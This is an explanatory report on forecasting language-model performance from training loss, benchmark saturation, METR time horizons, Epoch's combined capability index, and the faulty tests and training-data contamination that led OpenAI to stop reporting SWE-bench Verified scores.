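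The following example combines both steps, using the curve from Gundlach and colleagues and an invented test with four answer options, where b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 2.0 and k = 20. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps of training.

| Computation | Forecast loss | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.12 | 32% |
| 10²³ | 1.99 | 66% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 90% |

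A small error in the forecast loss can cause a large error in the forecast accuracy. If the forecast loss of the middle model is 0.02 (1%) too high, its forecast accuracy drops from 66% to 58%.

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, measured how much this matters. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and forecast the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The two-step method with a logistic curve had an average relative error of 6.4%, although it had fitted the smaller models closely. A formula that skips the loss and goes straight from computation C to accuracy had an error of 2.0%:

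−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step method has a larger error because mistakes in the first step grow in the second. But their direct formula needs small models that can already do the task to some extent. When fitting it, they left out results less than 5 points above chance. The formula's constants also depend on the training data. When the researchers trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

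### How often accuracy follows loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how regular the second step is. They re-analyzed results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024, from models of different sizes trained on several text collections and tested on 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its accuracy lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the validation loss, for example

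accuracy = a × e^(cL) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. As the loss improved, accuracy on the other 28 fell, changed direction, varied too erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

Lourie and colleagues give no numerical threshold for a close fit, so the 39% rests partly on their judgment. The remaining 61% of tasks aren't necessarily unpredictable. Tasks with a flat stretch and a steep rise fit an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic curve, better than a straight line. But it is hard to predict where the rise will begin using only models from the flat stretch.

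The choice of validation text also changed the conclusions. Comparing the losses of models trained on different data requires a common text, and there is no obvious choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection, and measured their loss on C4 and on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, both groups lay on the same curve of accuracy against loss when C4 was the validation text. With code, the C4 models seemed much better, because they reached the same accuracy at a higher loss. On CoQA, which consists of questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models seemed better with C4 as the validation text and worse with code.

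Both comparisons used the same models and task scores and differed only in the losses on the horizontal axis. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains very little, so models trained on C4 have a high loss on code, and that loss has little to do with how well they understand everyday situations or conversations.

How researchers set up a task can matter as much. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second project, DataDecide, on tasks both had used. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. Gadre's version offered fewer answer options, but the projects also used different prompts and model designs, so the number of options may not be the whole cause. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models' losses covered too narrow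 a range to show a trend, while Gadre's models covered a wider range and showed one.

The experimental setup at Apple partly explains why its forecasts were accurate despite these findings. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and one data mixture for their main results, chose twelve popular benchmarks, and excluded scores near chance. These choices remove several causes of irregularity that Lourie and colleagues describe.

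### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers had already disagreed about the flat stretch followed by a steep rise. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. If such jumps are real, a developer could train a model with a useful or dangerous ability that no smaller model had shown any sign of. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that a jump can result from the way a task is scored.

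Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model with per-token accuracy p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score on ten tokens | Loss per token, −log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.01 |

A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would have an exact-match score of 0.1%. Improving from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only about 11 points to that score, while improving from 0.80 to 0.99 adds about 80. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had been getting better at single tokens all along. In practice, errors are not independent, because an early mistake in a calculation usually causes later ones, but the same effect can still occur.

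This explains how a steady improvement can look like a jump, but before the jump the model is still almost useless to a person who needs the whole answer. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, a study mainly about effective rank, Billa (2026) trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, such as sorting, addition and multiplication. The average log probability of the correct answer crossed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically still between 0% and 15%.

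The midpoint is an arbitrary threshold, and a higher one narrows the gap. When the log probability had covered 75% of the distance to its final value, accuracy on the harder tasks was typically 30% to 65%, and at 90% of the distance it was 50% to 90%. But nobody knows the final value until training ends. A developer can see progress in a rising log probability before it shows in accuracy, but still has to find out which log probability corresponds to being able to do the task.

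Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some abilities still appeared suddenly after researchers switched to a smoother metric.

### Forecasting from scores near zero

The second step of the forecast has the same problem, because it needs some models whose accuracy has begun to rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, using Delphi, a family of models trained in the same way with different amounts of computation. Models trained with less than 10²² operations solved 0.5% to 2% of the problems, and the largest, trained with 10²³, solved 25.9%.

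Loss improved steadily in the small models. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, however, accuracy in this family stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even when the probabilities of correct answers are rising smoothly. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both steps of the two-step forecast to the smaller models, the forecast stayed close to zero at every size and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The logistic curve was fitted only to near-zero scores, which are compatible with a rise at almost any loss.

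Delphi's developers avoided this by fitting the second step to stronger models from other organizations. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this fixed the logistic curve, but the forecasts could still be poor. The largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in the forecast loss caused large errors in the predicted accuracy. Also, a developer training the strongest model so far has no stronger models to fit the second step to.

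Their own solution is to make the task easy enough that small models can do some of it. They chose each token of an answer by combining the tested model's predictions with those of a stronger model that was given the worked solution. They varied the stronger model's weight, fitted one curve to accuracy as a function of both computation and that weight, and used the curve to forecast accuracy with the weight at zero. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the target, the forecast came within 3 points of the true score. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' accuracies was 13 points too low.

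The method requires a worked solution to every problem. It also required several training runs for most model sizes, because random differences between runs affected the forecasts. With one run per size, the average forecast error across different sets of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

### Loss on one text predicts loss on another

The evidence so far concerns accuracy, which is where most of the irregularity arises. Loss on one text predicts loss on another much more reliably. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 saved copies of models and found that the two losses generally follow a shifted power law:

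L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on texts x and y, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach on them. The researchers fitted K and κ, then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read or common optimizer settings had almost no effect, and changing the tokenizer generally had a small effect. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that processes text very differently, moved the curve only slightly. Changing the pre-training data moved it a lot.

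The table shows some of their models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. The Pile and FineWeb-Edu are two more text collections.

| Pre-training data | Architecture | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
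| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Mamba and Llama models trained on the same data end up close together on both measures. Across datasets, average loss on general text would be a poor guide to task performance, since the models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but those trained on FineWeb-Edu do much better on the tasks. Models trained on the same data can also differ on a task. The two trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that collection, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss is 5.27 and Llama's is 5.73.

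"Loss on a task" here means the model's loss on the correct answer after reading the question, not its accuracy. One group of Mamba models never did better than chance on the harder version of the science questions, yet their losses followed the curve as closely as they did on other tasks. Forecasting accuracy therefore still requires the second step, with its difficulties.

### Comparing designs with the data held fixed

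Lourie, the first author on the critical 2025 paper, has since built on this result with Cho and other colleagues. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), they argue that people who want to improve a model's design don't need to forecast accuracy. If models with the same data and the same loss have the same abilities, the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less computation. They call this assumption the perplexity-capability correspondence and recommend checking it on a few easy tasks before relying on it.

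Lourie and colleagues used the approach to revisit whether transformers should normalize the numbers passing through the network before or after each layer's main computation. Developers had taken almost three years to settle on normalizing before. Using models with 4 to 134 million parameters, the researchers found that accuracy on several tasks followed the same trend against loss for both designs. Normalizing before also gave a lower loss for the same amount of computation at these sizes.

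Getting reliable curves from such small models took a lot of tuning. The power law was not visible with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size and became accurate only with 256. Even then, forecasts far beyond the tested sizes remained uncertain. If the two designs have different minimum losses, the fitted curves cross and normalizing after eventually gives lower loss, but if they share the same minimum, normalizing before stays ahead. The small models were not enough to determine which is true, so even the first step of the two-step forecast can fail far enough beyond the tested sizes.

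Because the correspondence requires fixed data, developers cannot use it for many decisions they care about, such as choosing between datasets, deciding how much code to mix with web text, or testing a new filter. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly. The correspondence also may not hold across models from different organizations, which rarely train on the same data.

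Even with fixed training data, loss may not reliably predict task performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied conventional training and note that one unusual method, which adds layers to a network as it trains, has changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy. They also tested models without fine-tuning them, which may explain why weight decay didn't affect their curves but did affect fine-tuned performance in Han and colleagues' experiments.

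### What averaging discards

All these formulas reduce a model's predictions to one average. Hu and colleagues tested whether using the losses on individual tokens would improve forecasts. They trained a neural network with about 20 million parameters to predict a language model's accuracy on a task later in training. Its inputs are the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 words of validation text and the model's accuracies on the task so far. The training data came from 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes, 24 datasets and 66 tasks.

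On new runs, the predictor used accuracies from the first fifth of training to forecast the rest. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The logistic curves had the advantage of using the true future loss, which a developer would have to forecast. Given two training runs, the predictor picked the one with the better final accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

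A version of the predictor that used only past accuracies achieved about 90% of this reduction in error. Past accuracies helped this much partly because the logistic method has a single curve for each task and cannot adjust to how a particular model has done so far. The probabilities of individual tokens supplied the other 10%, or roughly 0.16 points. When Hu and colleagues gave the predictor average probabilities instead, it did no better than with past accuracies alone.

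Averaging therefore discards useful information, but on most of these tasks, recovering it adds little for a developer who already knows a model's past accuracies. It helped more on some tasks, such as HellaSwag, where the individual probabilities cut the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points. On BoolQ, they cut it only from 5.7 to 5.3. All 66 tasks were classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers. The gain could be larger on harder tasks where every past accuracy is close to zero.

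Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a much larger gain when they had no past accuracies on the task. They compared 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They gave each model solutions written by stronger models and recorded ten statistics at every token, such as whether the solution's next token was the one the model ranked most likely. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, some of which gave more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was uncertain.

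On benchmarks that the researchers had not used to choose the combination, a combination of these measures produced a ranking of the models that correlated at 0.81 with their true ranking. The correlation for average loss on web text was 0.36. A weighted loss on the expert solutions did no better, at 0.33, so the choice of text doesn't explain the difference. But the combination was also fitted to known scores on other benchmarks, which gave it an advantage. The best single measure, selected with the same scores, reached 0.54.

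Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar result with seven models that each solved between 1.7% and 3.0% of a set of very hard questions. Ranking the models by their loss on correct solutions was no better than chance.

Token-level measures may be most useful for choosing training data, where average loss is least reliable. Patel and colleagues used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 datasets would produce the best billion-parameter model. Their best measure ranked the datasets as accurately as testing small models directly on the tasks, and it used about 10,000 times less computation.

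## Benchmarks that can no longer tell the best models apart

Loss usually falls a little further with every increase in computation, but a benchmark score cannot rise above 100%, and many level off earlier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. In 2020, when MMLU appeared, the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, and guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% unless it has seen the answers. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and developers have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

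Lee thinks the remaining differences could be random noise. Sampling error can't be the main source of that noise, because the standard error of a 90% score on 15,908 questions is only about a quarter of a point. But the percentage of faulty questions is larger than the five-point gap between the models, so a lead of a point or two may reflect how a model handles those questions more than its knowledge.

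### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this is among 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are both near the highest score the benchmark allows and too close together for the differences to be statistically reliable.

If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. All current models may share a weakness, in which case the benchmark would separate models again if a new kind of model overcame it. The benchmark itself can also be flawed. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, some automatic tests rejected correct programs.

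The definition does not use human performance, because good human baselines are often missing and two models can both outperform people while one is still clearly better than the other.

### The saturation index

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard and compare the highest, s₁, with the fifth highest, s₅. They first estimate the standard error of the gap between them:

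SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Here m is an "effective" number of questions, which by default is the square root of the real number n. They then divide the gap by its standard error and convert the result to an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

If the five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls toward 0. The researchers call an index of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

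Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88% on a benchmark with 500 questions.

| | Default, m = √500 ≈ 22 | Full size, m = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 9.4 points | 2.0 points |
| R | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Index | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Label | Very high | Moderate |

Miller uses the ordinary formula for a standard error, which includes the full number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the largest ones would almost never count as saturated. Some reduction is reasonable, since related questions tripled the standard error in Miller's example, the reading test DROP. But using the square root would increase DROP's standard error almost tenfold.

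The researchers tested how much their choices in the formula matter. When they replaced the square root of benchmark size with the full size, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% kept the same label. Using the top three models instead of the top five also gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48% kept their label. Most of the others moved to a neighboring label, but some moved further. The paper gives details for five benchmarks, and putting their full sizes into the same formula produces the last column of this table.

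| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Default index | Index with full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

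The order is the same in both columns, so the index is a fair way to rank benchmarks by saturation. But the labels depend heavily on a choice that has no firm statistical basis.

Another weakness is that the index measures only the first of the two conditions. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as an estimate of the maximum, so models that score close to each other always count as close to the maximum. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, and the researchers themselves describe it as stagnated. If five models scored between 48% and 50% on a test with 500 questions, the default index would be 0.98, higher than in the example with scores around 90%.

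### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

Most of the benchmarks came from model developers' own reports. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 such documents, published between January 2022 and November 2025, and generally kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them and had usable leaderboards. They added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. They therefore describe nearly half as saturated. Using the full number of questions in the formula could only lower the count of saturated benchmarks.

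Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those less than two years old, 43% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression that included many properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed target, though they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. After accounting for age, they found no clear link between saturation and how often a benchmark was cited.

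The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated calls for more caution because the index's formula includes the number of questions. A benchmark with more questions gets a lower index even if the gap between its models is the same. More questions do make small differences easier to detect, but this can be shown without studying 60 benchmarks.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the best models after years of use. The comparison with crowdsourced benchmarks is less certain because those were older on average. Age also seems to explain why multilingual benchmarks, which were 33 months old on average, appeared to last longer than English ones, which were 49 months old. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between multiple-choice and open-ended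 benchmarks.

Surprisingly, keeping the test questions private had no detectable benefit, and the researchers conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 4 of the 60 were picked at random, there would be a 6% chance that none of them were among the 29 saturated ones. So even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, a simple count would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps. The study leaves open how much it helps. Secrecy is also meant to prevent contamination, and it cannot stop uncontaminated scores from approaching 100%.

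### Humanity's Last Exam

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually write a harder one. In early 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions across many academic subjects. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, helped create it. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set in the paper that introduced it. Lee reports a best score at release of 13.4%, by OpenAI's o3-mini, and a leading score of 44.7% in April 2026, by Google's Gemini 3.1. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

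Fable 5.2 could use tools, so some of the improvement may come from them. Even so, the best score rose by 66 points in less than two years, while a 43-point rise on MMLU took about three years.

When Akhtar and colleagues collected their data, Humanity's Last Exam still separated the leading models well, with 11.4 points between first and fifth. One model's high score doesn't change that if the others are far behind. But a model has already scored 74.2%, which leaves future models fewer than 26 points to gain, and any errors in the answer key would reduce that further. The exam's creators have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on it.

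### Measuring models by the length of human tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed a measure with no fixed maximum, called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete with 50% probability, measured by how long a human expert would take. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of the expert's work. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

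METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hired professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean. Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

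P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is 50%. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon" is then one hour.

Measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete puts models of very different ability on one scale. GPT-2 could complete tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, which Lee calculates is 5,400 times as long. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days on the newer set of tasks.

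The scale has no maximum, but any particular set of tasks limits how far METR can measure, because finding where a model's success rate falls to 50% requires tasks that the model often fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), an essay by a member of METR's staff, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved at least some of the time 14 of the set's 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

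A saturated test usually gives the best models nearly the same score, but METR's measure gives them different scores with very wide confidence intervals, and on a chart those differences can look like a large improvement. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are "unreliable with our current task suite".

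The human times are another source of error at the top of the range. The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

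The doubling time is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its earlier set of 170 tasks with the set of 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Both sets show rapid growth, but these data don't give a precise rate.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) says that its logistic fit is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives to that fit lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it.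 Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Longer tasks would restore some precision, but they are expensive. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for several weeks to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the updated measurement that METR released in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can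 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The open-ended tasks had very different results. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models had improved so quickly on tasks with checkable answers that the original set had become too easy, but that set barely tested judgment, where models still had plenty of room to improve.

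### Combining many benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI takes another approach to the ceiling. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, easy and hard, so that no single one has to cover the whole range. The method comes from the statistics of school and university tests, where it is known as item response theory. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

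score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer program looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark. Suppose the steepness is 1 for every benchmark and an old model scores 50% on an easy one, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. By the formula, its ability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. If the newest model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its ability is 4 units above the old model's, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

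Epoch AI can therefore keep using a long series of results after individual benchmarks have stopped being useful. But a saturated benchmark contributes very little information about the best models. On this curve, going from 98% to 99% represents the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions or lucky answers can have a large effect. Where the answer key limits honest scores to 93%, as on MMLU, the curve is also wrong near the top, because it approaches 100% as ability increases. The positions of the strongest models must be estimated mainly from the few benchmarks that are still hard for them.

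Combining scores can average out some errors that are specific to one benchmark, but not errors that many benchmarks share, such as those caused by developers training on questions from most of them. If all the benchmarks consist of short, self-contained questions, the combined score measures only the ability to answer that kind of question.

A single number also doesn't show how a model's ability varies between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model's position on a combined scale therefore depends on which kinds of task the benchmarks include.

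This matters when forecasters convert one measure into another, as some have done by using Epoch's index to estimate time horizons for models that METR has not measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks greatly overestimate what models can do in practice. The comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly. METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. The gap is strong evidence against using the converted horizons to forecast the length of research tasks that models can take over.

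### When a saturated benchmark means a solved task

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, then saturation means the task can be considered solved. A spelling test that every pupil passes can't be used to rank the pupils, but it does show that they can spell the words on it.

The argument is sound for benchmarks where scores are near the highest achievable. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the five best models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of about five problems. The argument doesn't apply to LiveBench, where the top scores are also similar but are only around 79%, so models still have room to improve. Even Math-500 is uncertain evidence, because Akhtar and colleagues list it as contaminated, meaning that a model may have seen some of the problems during training. A near-perfect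 score on one attempt also doesn't guarantee that a model will be right every time it repeats a task.

If the test is valid and the questions are new to the models, a tie at the top helps anyone who needs exactly that task done, because they can choose the cheapest or fastest of the tied models. A developer who wants to know whether the next model is more capable needs a different test.

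## SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers had used for about a year and a half as the standard measure of how well AI can fix software. By early 2026, scores on it were levelling off at around 80%. That February, OpenAI, which had helped create the set, stopped reporting scores on it after its staff found that many of the hardest tasks had faulty tests and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

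### How hidden tests grade a patch

Jimenez and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a report of a bug or missing feature, called an issue, that was posted on the code-sharing website GitHub and later resolved by a programmer. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It works as an agent, using a surrounding program called a scaffold to search files, edit them and run commands. Its answer is a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

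Automatic tests are then run on the patched code. Some tests fail on the old code and pass after the original programmer's fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Others pass both before and after that fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The patch must pass all the tests, which the model never sees.

The programmers who fixed the issues wrote most of these tests to confirm that their own fixes worked, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was obsolete, but the developers had worked out the required wording while discussing the fix, and nobody could have guessed it from the issue alone.

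OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track whether its models could act autonomously, but faulty tasks made the models look less capable than they were. OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any one found a severe problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers had flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions, with some overlap. The Verified set, released in August 2024, consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

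GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set with the best scaffold, compared with 16% on the original. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that some of the tasks were probably in the internet text used to train models.

SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow part of programming. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the website-building software Django. They estimate that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty.

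### The audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

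The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which accepts only one way of writing the solution. One such task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. The issue is a request for these diagrams to show the data types that programmers have noted in their code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created but the issue doesn't mention. A patch without a function of that name fails immediately, even if it produces correct diagrams.

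Another 18.8% had overly broad tests, which checked for things the description didn't ask for. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original programmer had fixed three issues with one function. The task describes only one of them, a missing solution to a certain kind of equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

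### A ceiling of 84%

The faulty tasks may explain why scores had levelled off. If 59.4% of the 138 tasks are faulty, that is about 82, or 16% of the full set. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best model at the time solved about 14 fewer tasks than that.

The calculation assumes that the other 418 tasks are sound, although OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found difficult. It also depends on the reviewers' judgment. Brand and Denain had checked 40 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve and considered 14 (35%) faulty, a much lower share than OpenAI found.

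Most importantly, it assumes that no model can pass a faulty test, which turned out to be false. Anthropic later reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 30 failed tasks. Even if all 30 were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model must have passed more than 50 faulty ones. So 84% is not a ceiling, but if OpenAI's count is right, any model that scores higher has passed tests that a correct solution could easily fail.

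In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) measured how often agents pass such tests. To find these tests, they had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. They counted a task's tests as too strict only if both models judged that it could. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

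It flagged 117 tasks, or 23%, in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest. Strict tests therefore make a task much harder but rarely impossible, since an agent may happen to make the same choices as the original programmer.

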